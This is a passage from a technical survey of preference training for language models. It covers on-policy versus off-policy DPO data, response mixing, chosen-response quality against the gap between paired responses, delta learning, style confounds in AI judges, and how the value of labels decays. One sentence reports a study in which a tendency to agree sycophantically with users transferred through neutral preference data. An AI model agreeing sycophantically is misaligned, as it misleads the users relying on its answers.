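A simpler way to combine the sources is to put both kinds of data in one training set, as Li and Khashabi (2025) did in *SIMPLEMIX*. They came to this method by asking whether the best source depends on the task. Earlier studies had found that on-policy training helped most on school mathematics and least on general conversation, so Li and Khashabi expected a learner's own responses to help mainly on tasks with right and wrong answers and to make little difference on open-ended ones.

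Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on either UltraFeedback's response pairs or the model's own responses to the same prompts. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled both sets. Training on the model's own responses gave higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2's mathematics prompts (by 5.7 points) and coding prompts (by 7.0). Training on UltraFeedback's responses gave higher win rates on creative writing (by 2.9 points) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). Answer length did not explain the pattern.

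The hypothesis is plausible, because a learner that makes a particular mistake in algebra needs that mistake corrected, whereas a request for a holiday destination has many good answers that the learner may never produce. But the evidence is weak. Li and Khashabi had a model sort the 805 prompts into 16 categories, an average of 50 each, and a win rate near 30% on 50 prompts has a standard error of more than six percentage points. The mathematics scores also measure which answer an AI judge preferred, which isn't always the correct one.

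The results for mixing are stronger. SIMPLEMIX draws half of its responses from the learner and half from the existing dataset, and keeps the total number of pairs the same. The table shows length-controlled win rates for two learners and two datasets.

| Learner and dataset | Others' responses | Own responses | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
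| Tulu 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

The mixture was best every time. Li and Khashabi report that it beat a single source by an average of 6.03% (in percentage points), which matches the average for Tulu 3 alone. The average advantage is about 3.0 points for Llama 3.1 and about 4.5 for the two learners together. For Tulu 3, the mixture also beat HyPO, which is DPO with an added KL penalty on the learner's own responses, by at least 2.5 points on both datasets.

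More variety alone did not produce this gain. Li and Khashabi made Llama 3.1's own responses more varied, either by raising the sampling temperature or by asking the model for a different answer each time. This made the responses worse, and the models trained on them were also worse, with win rates between 21.4% and 26.9%. Varied responses from other models seem to help because many of those responses are also good.

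Li and Khashabi then asked which of UltraFeedback's pairs were worth keeping. They ranked the pairs by quality, probability under the learner, reward gap and dissimilarity between the two responses, and kept between 10% and 50% of them. Selecting for quality worked best at every size except 50%. Adding the best 40% of pairs to an equal amount of on-policy data improved on the ordinary mixture.

This result appears to favour quality over relevance, but Li and Khashabi measured relevance poorly. They used the total log-probability of both responses, without correcting for length as Zhou and colleagues did, so their method tends to select short responses, whether or not these resemble what the learner would write.

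Developers can also use the two sources in sequence, as in Zephyr's best run. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a Swiss family of open models, reports that online DPO on fresh responses was enough for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the 70-billion-parameter model trained in the same way gave short, brittle answers. The developers therefore trained the larger model with DPO on fixed pairs from 24 other models first, and then on its own responses. After both steps, its average score on their tests had risen from 55.3% to 61.2%.

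One possible reason the larger model needed outside data is that its own responses were worse to learn from. Before preference training, 10.6% of its outputs were degenerate, compared with 1.7% for the smaller model. This is consistent with the idea that a learner of any size benefits from other models' responses until its own are good enough.

A single pair can also mix responses from different sources. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), a study of language models that act as counsellors, first used scripted bad replies as the rejected responses. After DPO, the model ranked nearly 80% of the training pairs correctly, but its own writing did not change because training had lowered the probability of replies it already avoided. Its behaviour changed only after the experimenters added its own failed replies as rejected responses. Relevance may therefore matter more for the rejected response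 than for the chosen one. In the earlier safety experiments, however, pairing GPT-4o's responses with the learner's gave some of the worst results, so a relevant rejected response isn't enough.

### Why a weak learner's own responses may teach little

Several explanations could account for Zephyr's poor first round on its own responses. One is that a weak learner's responses are all about equally bad, so comparing them provides little information. In that case, a developer can get more informative comparisons by drawing more samples. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), which describes a Russian-language model, had the learner write 16 responses to each prompt and paired the best with the worst, to remove ambiguous comparisons. If scores were normally distributed, the average gap between the best and worst of 16 would be about three times that between the two responses Zephyr wrote.

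The control with Llama-3's pairs supports this explanation. Those pairs were much better than Zephyr's own, but both responses in each pair came from the same model, and Zephyr gained about as much from them as from its own. The Mistral experiment shows the explanation's limits, because Mistral's own pairs contained the best and worst of five responses and still did worse than Qwen's. More sampling widens the gap between the two responses but can't supply a good answer that the learner almost never writes. Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh responses help most when the best ones are rare. Their finding doesn't contradict this, because their learners could reach those responses in small steps and had a reward that measured each step accurately.

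Another possibility is that the judge is unreliable on poor text. PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters, and if it labels two bad answers almost at random, the learner trains on noise. More samples would then help less than a better judge. Two results suggest that this is not the full explanation. Llama-3's responses were not poor, and PairRM's labels on them were no more useful to Zephyr at first. With ArmoRM, a different judge, Mistral's own responses were still less useful than Qwen's.

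Li and Khashabi's results are more favourable to the idea. Tulu 3 started with a win rate of 8.5%, close to Zephyr's 8.1%, but training on its own responses worked slightly better than training on UltraFeedback's. Their judge was almost 70 times the size of PairRM. But Tulu 3 had also been trained differently, and they used a different $\beta$, so the judge may not be the reason. Relabelling Zephyr's original pairs with the larger judge would test this directly.

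The remaining explanation is that the tests reward the style of strong models. GPT-4 ranked UltraFeedback's responses and wrote some of them, and GPT-4 Turbo writes the comparison answers in AlpacaEval 2 and judges which answer is better. A learner could therefore win more often by sounding like GPT-4, without giving more useful answers.

Sun and colleagues give an example of this worry. When asked to complete "She was wearing a ____ dress" with one appropriate word, Zephyr originally answered "Red". The version with the highest win rate instead listed several adjectives, used each in a sentence describing the dress, and offered more help. A single example proves little, but the win rate had quadrupled, and correcting for length removes only part of a judge's preference for elaborate answers.

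The control with Llama-3's pairs can't rule out this explanation. Both responses in each pair had the same polished style, so comparing them didn't train Zephyr to adopt it. But in UltraFeedback, polished responses were often preferred to plain ones. The Mistral result is harder to explain by style, because both responses in Qwen's pairs came from Qwen.

Tests with fixed correct answers are the best way to separate style from ability. Li and Khashabi used eight benchmarks that check answers against a reference or a rule, such as multiple-choice questions on science and common sense. In all four settings, training on other models' responses and training on the learner's own gave average scores within half a point of each other. Training on a mixture of both beat the better of the two by 0.4 to 1.1 points. The mixture's advantage is therefore not only stylistic, though it is much smaller than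 one would expect from the win rates. Sun and colleagues report no such tests for Zephyr, so it is unclear how much of its 12.7-point gain came from improved ability.

The choice of judge can also change which method looks best. *LSC-DPO* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to rescore published Llama-3 models that an older version of GPT-4 had ranked on Arena-Hard, and the ranking changed substantially. Zephyr's reversal between rounds is probably too large to be a quirk of one judge, but the gap of one to three points between Qwen's pairs and the learners' own could easily be explained that way.

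## Whether the level of the responses or the gap between them matters

Pairs from a strong model may help a learner because both responses are good, or because one is clearly better than the other. Pan, Cai and colleagues argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a learner can improve from two responses that are both worse than its own, if the difference between them is informative. Neither group treats relevance as the main factor. Both ran their main experiments on the same learner, a version of Tulu 3 8B that had been trained to imitate example responses but had no preference training.

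### The argument for the chosen response

Let $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses in a dataset, and suppose that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. Pan and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

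Training therefore favours whatever is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones, even if the judge doesn't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the formula reduces to $\pi_c$, so the learner's responses become exactly as good as the chosen ones. The rejected responses may matter less, since replacing some bad rejected responses with other bad ones changes little if neither kind appears among the chosen responses. The ratio is close to zero for both.

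However, developers often set $\beta$ to about 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose that quality lies on a line, and that the scores of the chosen, rejected and reference responses are normally distributed with means $c$, $r$ and $m$ and a standard deviation of 1. The optimal policy then has a mean of

$$m + \frac{c-r}{\beta}$$

The level of the chosen responses has dropped out, leaving only the gap. With $\beta = 0.1$, a learner that starts at 6 and trains on chosen responses averaging 3 and rejected responses averaging 2 would move to 16. So the formula that Pan and colleagues use to argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters can also support the rival account. However, such a dataset contains hardly any responses near 6, so the learner has to extrapolate far beyond the data.

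Pan and colleagues also prove that a DPO step leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response is absent from the data. Their proof assumes the learner can adjust each response separately, so it doesn't cover learners whose responses share features, such as the one in Song and colleagues' artificial example.

### Varying one response at a time

For their main experiment, Pan and colleagues took about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts with five responses each and ranked the responses with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They built datasets from different ranks. The last column of the table averages scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and truthfulness, all scored against fixed answers or by rules.

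| Chosen and rejected responses | Gap in reward score | AlpacaEval 2 | Four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best and worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best and low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best and high | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High and worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium and worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low and worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the quality of the chosen response clearly matters more than that of the rejected one. The "best and low" and "low and worst" datasets have similar gaps, but their win rates differ by almost nine points. On the other tests, the difference is much smaller. Making the rejected response worse raised the average from 69.1 to 71.2, and making the chosen response better raised it from 68.3 to 71.2. Part of the chosen response's apparent importance may therefore reflect an AI judge's preference for polished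 answers.

A further experiment changed only the rejected responses. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. For another learner, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. Improving both responses while keeping the gap at about 3.5 raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. This is good evidence that the level of the responses matters when the gap stays the same, at least on AlpacaEval 2.

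### When the learner writes the rejected response

Pan and colleagues also claim that online DPO reduces to supervised training, in which the learner simply imitates the chosen responses. They consider a setting where the chosen responses are fixed and the current learner writes every rejected one. When $\beta$ is small, each pair's weight in the gradient is close to one half. The pushes against the rejected responses then cancel on average, because the learner's probabilities always add up to one:

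$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

What remains is the push towards the chosen responses, plus a smaller term that acts as a KL penalty.

In the experiment, this form of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and supervised training on the same responses scored 35.8%. On the other tests, the two were within a point of each other. But the claim covers only a special case, because in most online DPO the learner also writes the chosen responses, so they improve as the learner does.

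The rejected responses also mattered, and in this comparison the ones less relevant to the learner's current behaviour worked better. When Pan and colleagues paired the same chosen responses with the worst ones in the dataset, the learner averaged 71.2 on the four other tests, compared with 68.6 when it wrote the rejected responses itself.

A small share of on-policy data helped on AlpacaEval 2. Putting the learner's own responses into 10% of the pairs raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and putting them into 20% raised it to 39.2%. When the chosen responses were poorer, the gain was only one or two points. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies the benefit of good chosen responses but can't replace them. This supports a conditional version of the weak claim about relevance, although truthfulness scores fell by about two points. Relevance may not explain the whole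 gain. The main text describes the learner's responses as rejected ones, but the published algorithm makes the best of eight samples the chosen response if it outscores the existing one.

### Learning from two weaker responses

Geng and colleagues first tested their hypothesis on the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 such sections per response. They trained it either to imitate responses with a given number of sections or to prefer responses with one number of sections over responses with another.

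| Training | Sections per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| Imitate responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Imitate responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
| Choose between two responses with 3 sections | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three sections reduced the number of sections it wrote, as expected, but training it to prefer three sections to two raised the number far beyond anything in the data. The reversed and equal pairs show that the direction of the difference caused the increase. Learning from differences can overshoot because a comparison shows which direction is better but not where to stop. In this case, the trained model turned almost every word into a heading.

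In the full-scale experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data for Tulu 3. The original recipe used responses from strong models, including some with 70 billion parameters, and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. Geng and colleagues instead had a small model write every chosen response and an even smaller model from the same family write every rejected one, without anyone judging the individual pairs. The table shows averages over 11 tests.

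| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Learner's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the original data, but this is not clear evidence that a learner can improve from responses weaker than its own, because Qwen 2.5 3B scored slightly above the learner overall and twice as high on a test of competition mathematics. The 1.5B model provides better evidence. It scored 66.2 on school mathematics, below the learner's 76.0, yet training on its pairs raised the learner to 79.8. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 7.2 against the learner's 12.2, and the learner rose to 15.8.

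Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback to keep only responses from models weaker than Llama 3. Supervised training on the chosen responses lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. For Tulu 3, DPO on pairs whose chosen responses came from the 3B Qwen model worked better than supervised training on responses from a 72B model. This second comparison may understate the general value of supervised training, because Tulu 3 had already been trained this way on responses from people and GPT-4o.

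### Two weak teachers and a better student

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with logistic regression. Each question is a random list of $d$ numbers, and its correct answer, 0 or 1, depends on a hidden vector $\theta^*$. A student model and two teacher models answer using their own vectors, $\theta_0$, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$. A model's accuracy depends only on the cosine of the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$. These cosines are $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$, with $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$.

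Training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's answer and less likely to give the worse teacher's. On average, this moves its vector in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The better teacher's vector points more towards the truth, so the difference does too, however inaccurate both teachers are. But $v$ also contains their errors. The student improves at first if

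$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's vector, scaled to length one, and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The left side is the useful signal, and the right side measures how far the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. With many dimensions, random errors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the right side is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs satisfy the condition once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

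The improvement can be tiny, though. If the errors of all three models are exactly perpendicular, stopping at the best point in this example raises the student's accuracy from 80.0% to 80.2%. Training for about twice as long brings it back to 80%, and training indefinitely lowers it to 57%. The theory explains why weak teachers can help and why training has to stop in time, but not why Tulu 3 gained six points.

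It also leaves out relevance. Every question has only two possible answers, so a teacher can't give one that is foreign to the learner. In language, the learner is usually very unlikely to write another model's response word for word.

### What Olmo 3 adopted

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, applies the recipe to pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. It keeps the pairing by model size but does not use weak chosen responses. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as the learner, the learner averaged 70.3, the model that wrote the chosen responses 83.2, and the model that wrote the rejected responses 35.1.

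Even so, imitating the chosen responses lowered the learner's score to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The developers suspect that the chosen responses were worse than the examples the learner had already imitated. Whatever the reason, the result counts against the view that the learner mainly absorbs the quality of the chosen response, because the chosen responses were the same in both cases and the learner improved only when training contrasted them with worse ones.

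For the version of the model that answers without long reasoning, the developers compared several ways of making pairs.

| Preference data | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous generation, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer response models and a newer GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak models' responses | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 |
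| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair together | 60.4 |

Better responses and a better judge brought no improvement until the developers deliberately made the rejected responses worse. They think the newer models were all so good that the responses in each pair differed little. Combining the two kinds of pair gave the best result, although about 70% of the gain over the Qwen pairs alone came from a single reasoning test.

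Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a logic test rose until the learner had trained on 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell, so the developers treated dataset size as a setting to tune. The pattern in the scores is consistent with the risk of overshooting in the experiment with bold headings.

### What else separates a large model from a small one

If the same two models write every pair, anything that distinguishes them also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, express this as a formula. If the chosen model shows some feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, a classifier that sees only this feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

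$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Suppose the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the small one in 30%. Bullet points alone then identify the chosen response 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs from the same models doesn't change this.

Curci and colleagues replaced the responses in a dataset built for OLMo 2 1B with responses from one pair of models at a time. The original dataset, which used many source models and an AI judge, raised the learner's average score by 4.8 points. The single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 points on average. During training, learners became much better at ranking the single-pair responses than the original ones, but their own answers did not improve to match. In one set of mathematics responses, formatting alone perfectly separated chosen from rejected responses.

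When Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, results improved for three of four learners but stayed well below those from the original data. Whether style caused these results remains uncertain, because they did not remove the stylistic differences and train again. Their findings also conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that training the larger OLMo 2 7B on Qwen 2.5 pairs worked as well as training it on the original data. The two studies used different learners and model pairs, and either difference could explain the conflict.

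Differences in behaviour may also carry over. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training on neutral prompts can pass on a tendency to agree with the user.

### How far the two accounts conflict

Geng and colleagues trained Tulu 3 on preference pairs from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Performance rose with the gap in quality between the two responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered until it roughly matched the learner's own, and mattered little beyond that. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the learner worse than before training, although the chosen responses were excellent.

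Label accuracy may explain why this seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, whose pairs of best and second-best responses worked well. Geng and colleagues labelled pairs by model size. GPT-4o agreed with these labels 80.5% of the time for the 3B and 1.5B models. Agreement was probably much lower for two strong models of similar ability, so a small gap also meant inaccurate labels. Pan and colleagues ranked each pair with a reward model, so their small-gap pairs should have had more accurate labels.

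Each account may also hold over a different range of response quality. If Pan and colleagues' poorer chosen responses were worse than the learner's own, both accounts predict that better ones would help. Scoring the learner's responses with the same reward model would test whether they were worse. The choice of benchmark doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because training on Geng and colleagues' best pairs also gave a higher score on AlpacaEval 2 than training on the original Tulu 3 data (36.1% against 32.8%), even though the chosen responses in those pairs were of lower quality.

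A threshold for the gap would also explain mixed results on how to pick the rejected response. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pairing the best response with the worst worked about as well as pairing it with a random one. With five responses and normally distributed scores, random pairing reduces the average gap from 2.3 to about 1.5 standard deviations. Both gaps may be large enough when the responses vary widely in quality, but random pairing may leave too small a gap when all the models generating the responses are strong, as in the *Olmo 3* experiments.

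Pairs with a small gap can still be useful for imitation. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap in ratings and trained a Llama-3-8B model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Smaller gaps gave worse results. But when they used DPO on the clearer pairs first and then had the learner imitate the chosen responses from the closest pairs, it improved further. Imitation can work without a contrast between two responses, provided the chosen one is better than what the learner already writes. This learner started with a win rate of only 3.7% on AlpacaEval 2, so it had much more to gain from imitation than Tulu 3 did.

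### When a difference is relevant but its responses are not

Neither account explains why the DeepMind learner gained so little from pairs written by two much-improved versions of itself. Those pairs contained excellent responses with a clear gap between them, so relevance still matters even when the data has both quality and contrast.

The delta learning results suggest a different way to define it. For a small update, the change in the learner's average reward on a prompt is approximately

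$$\Delta J \;\approx\; \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(r^*(x,y),\; \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

This is the covariance, over the learner's own responses, between the true reward of a response and the change in its log-probability. The two compared responses affect this covariance only through the changes in log-probability they cause. A comparison helps if training on it makes the learner's better responses more likely relative to its worse ones, even if the learner wouldn't write either compared response.

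In the experiment with bold headings, preferring three sections to two evidently also made the model favour seven over five. Similarly, the pupil could learn from two essays by younger children if one is better because its paragraphs are clearer. She already writes better than both children, but she can still make her own paragraphs clearer.

This counts against the strong claim if relevance means resemblance to the learner's responses. The weak claim still holds, because a difference between two of the learner's own responses is more likely to carry over to its other responses than a difference between two unfamiliar ones. Even then, it may not carry over, as with Razin and colleagues' pairs of similar refusals. A comparison can also become less useful as the learner changes, which may partly explain why Zephyr gained much less from its second round on UltraFeedback than from its first.

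Developers could measure this kind of relevance directly by scoring a sample of the learner's responses, training briefly on a batch of pairs from another source, and checking whether the better responses in the sample became more likely relative to the worse ones. A batch that only taught the learner to tell two other models apart by their formatting would fail this test, however much the two models differed in quality.

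## What relevance implies for scaling preference-based training

A developer with more money for preference data can buy more comparisons of the same kind, or pay to keep the comparisons close to the learner's current outputs. Studies of dataset size examine the first option, but most measure the accuracy of a reward model, and only a few then train a policy with it.

### Returns to larger datasets

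Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets, which held between 30,000 and 200,000 comparisons each. More data generally raised accuracy on unseen pairs from the same dataset. In the dataset that benefited most, each doubling added 2.4% to 4.7%, and larger models gained less than smaller ones. On RewardBench, whose pairs come from elsewhere, extra data brought little or no improvement for most datasets and tasks. In one case, 10,000 comparisons from a safety dataset worked better than 140,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

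Shen and colleagues conclude that a larger dataset is no better than a smaller one that is more relevant to the task. Relevance to a task is different from relevance to a learner, which they couldn't measure because they had no learner. As each dataset grew, its average relevance to any given policy presumably stayed about the same, but the experiment can't show whether that policy would have improved.

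In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies as well as reward models. They first fitted the reward models to solutions of up to 11,000 mathematics questions, and tested how well these models picked the best of 4 or 64 answers from GLM4-9B-chat. More questions and more solutions per question both helped, but for the same total number of solutions, having more questions was better. The solutions came from the same family of models as the test answers, so the data were fairly relevant at every size. However, the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, which is easier to judge than a preference.

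The gains from more data were much smaller in policy training. Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward model's scores kept rising, but results on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly and then levelled off. The policy was writing new responses throughout, so stale responses can't explain the plateau. The reward model stayed the same, and Hou and colleagues suspect its errors were partly responsible. A larger reward model fitted to the same data helped. The policy's average score on five tests was 50.7 before PPO, 52.3 after PPO with a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one.

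Adding prompts can even reduce performance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a method that selects prompts before PPO performed worse when the share of newly collected data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The paper's explanation is that good training prompts are scarce.

Two later projects used far more comparisons. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and used readers' votes as labels. They trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. With more data, models of every size became better at spotting deliberately flawed answers, but only the largest improved consistently on questions with a correct answer. None improved steadily at predicting the tastes of people or AI judges, perhaps because some of those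 judges favour long or heavily formatted answers.

Some of the benefit carried over to policy training. Wang and colleagues fitted two 72-billion-parameter preference models to the same in-house comparisons, after first training one of the models on StackExchange, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with the StackExchange model scored higher in programming (64.5 against 56.6) and creative writing (78.1 against 73.5), but almost the same on AlpacaEval (91.0 against 90.9). This compares 15 million StackExchange pairs with none, so it doesn't show what the last five million added.

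People wrote all the StackExchange answers, so their relevance to the policy was presumably low no matter how many pairs the model had seen. The comparisons were still useful, which counts against the strong claim for data used to train a reward model. The later in-house comparisons may have adapted what the model had learned to the kind of text that policies produce.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million public pairs from more than 40 sources and kept 26 million. They began with about a million pairs and worked in eight rounds. In each, they found human-checked pairs that the current reward model ranked wrongly, retrieved similar pairs from the public pool, and had language models relabel these using human-checked examples as a guide. The final reward models performed much better for their size. One with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 70.9 on seven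 benchmarks, about the same as the group's earlier 27-billion-parameter model (71.2). Because the data grew and became cleaner at the same time, the improvement can't be attributed to quantity alone. The team selected pairs to address the reward model's weaknesses, without regard to any particular learner.

The best evidence on quantity comes from *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with DPO in three rounds. In each round, the current model answered questions and a Skywork-Reward-V2 model labelled the answers. Relevance was therefore about equally high whether the model answered all the questions or a random 30% of them.

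Answering all the questions worked much better. On nine tests with fixed answers, Llama-3-8B gained 5.7 points instead of 2.6, Qwen3-4B gained 8.6 instead of 5.2, and Qwen3-1.7B gained 4.8 instead of 1.9. The larger set also meant more updates, which may account for part of the difference, but quantity evidently still matters when the responses are fresh. The flat results in the other studies may be due as much to unchanging judges and unsuitable data as to any natural limit on how many comparisons a learner can use.

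### How a comparison loses value

The number of useful comparisons in a preference dataset depends on when the learner trains on it. A comparison can lose value because the learner has already learned the lesson in it, or because the learner no longer writes anything like the two responses. The pupil could learn a great deal in September from a hundred verdicts on drafts with muddled paragraphs, but little from the same verdicts in June, when her paragraphs are clear.

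Comparisons lose value at different rates. A preference for short answers applies to almost anything a learner might write, so comparisons that teach it may stay useful for a long time. Some even gain value. For example, Llama-3's response pairs helped Zephyr more after a round of training on UltraFeedback than before it.

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the rate matters. Suppose a training run has six equal stages, and the developer has a budget equal to the price of 6,000 labels. Each batch of labels compares responses from the learner as it is at that moment, and preparing a batch costs as much as 400 labels. The developer spends the rest of the budget on labels, spread evenly over the stages, and uses each label once. A label is worth 1 if the learner uses it in the stage when the developer collected it, and it loses a fixed percentage of its remaining value with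 each stage after that.

| Number of batches | Labels after preparation costs | Total value if labels lose 30% per stage | Total value if labels lose 3% per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,600 | 2,750 | 5,200 |
| 2 | 5,200 | 3,800 | 5,050 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 4,080 | 4,730 |
| 6 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |

If labels lose 30% of their value per stage, three batches are best, and a single batch would need a budget about 45% larger to provide the same value. If labels lose only 3% per stage, a single batch is best, because the money saved on preparation is worth more than having fresher labels.

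The calculation also shows what happens when a developer supports a longer run by buying a bigger batch at the start. If the learner uses $n$ labels per stage and each label keeps a fraction $r$ of its value from one stage to the next, the value of the batch after $K$ stages is

$$n\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{K-1}) \;=\; n\,\frac{1-r^K}{1-r} \;<\; \frac{n}{1-r}$$

If a developer collects 1,000 labels per stage and existing labels lose 30% of their value at each new stage, the full dataset can never be worth more than 3,333 fresh labels, even if the developer buys 100,000. With a loss of 3%, the limit is about 33,000.

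None of the studies of dataset size measured this rate. In the simulated walking task, 60 queries about recent behaviour did at least as well as 150 less relevant ones. That would make the less relevant queries at most 40% as useful, but the result was noisy and the method included other improvements. A constant rate is also a simplification. In the DeepMind experiments, mild shuffling did little harm and heavy shuffling did a lot, so labels may lose value slowly at first and faster later. If so, developers could use each batch for a while with almost no loss of value.

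### Collecting human judgements repeatedly

The most thorough way to keep data relevant is to have people compare responses from each new version of the learner. The developer generates pairs of responses from a recent checkpoint, or saved version of the model, and human workers compare them. The developer then adds the comparisons to the dataset, trains a new reward model and then a new policy, and repeats the process with that policy.

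Meta collected preference data for Llama 2, released in 2023, in 14 stages by Lambert's count. Shen and colleagues report that Llama 2's developers found reward-model accuracy was still improving with 2.9 million examples. If later stages used newer checkpoints, the data became fresher as it grew, so the trend combines the effects of quantity and freshness.

According to Lambert, a smaller contract with a data company costs about $500,000 and might last six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The two sides use the early deliveries to refine the instructions, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of them for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

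Each delivery brings new responses and new judgements, but earlier deliveries keep ageing. The checkpoint that wrote the responses may be out of date by the time the developer has trained on them. Data companies also schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so a developer can't easily pause collection when training goes wrong, and may have to keep paying for comparisons of responses from a checkpoint it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on data that never contributes to a final model.

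These difficulties make each batch expensive to prepare, which favours a few large batches over many small ones. They also mean that a developer can train on fresh human data only if its training system can use each batch promptly. Comparisons that sit unused while engineers adapt the software lose value, just as comparisons bought too early do.

In his November 2026 edition, Lambert still describes the need for on-policy data as an important assumption in collecting preferences. He notes that developers use the term loosely, for responses from the current family of models and not strictly the latest version. He says the need is not well documented, and he supports it partly by citing reports that Llama 2 and early versions of Claude went through several rounds of RLHF.

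The leading laboratories have published little evidence. Lambert writes that nobody outside them knows how they balance human and AI judgements for their latest models. No open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Academic studies find that AI-generated preference data work about as well as human data, but the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. They may have measured how quickly comparisons lose value for very large models, but outsiders have to rely on experiments with much smaller ones.

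### Labelling fresh responses with AI judges

When an AI judge replaces people, as in online AI feedback, preparing a new batch costs almost nothing, so the batches can be small. The main expense is the computing used to generate the responses and train on them.

The plateau that Hou and colleagues observed shows that fresh responses may add little after a certain point if the judge scoring them never improves. Human labels may then be most useful for updating the judge. A new human comparison that corrects a mistake in a reward model can change the scores of thousands of later responses, whereas the same comparison in a DPO dataset affects the learner only when it trains on that pair.

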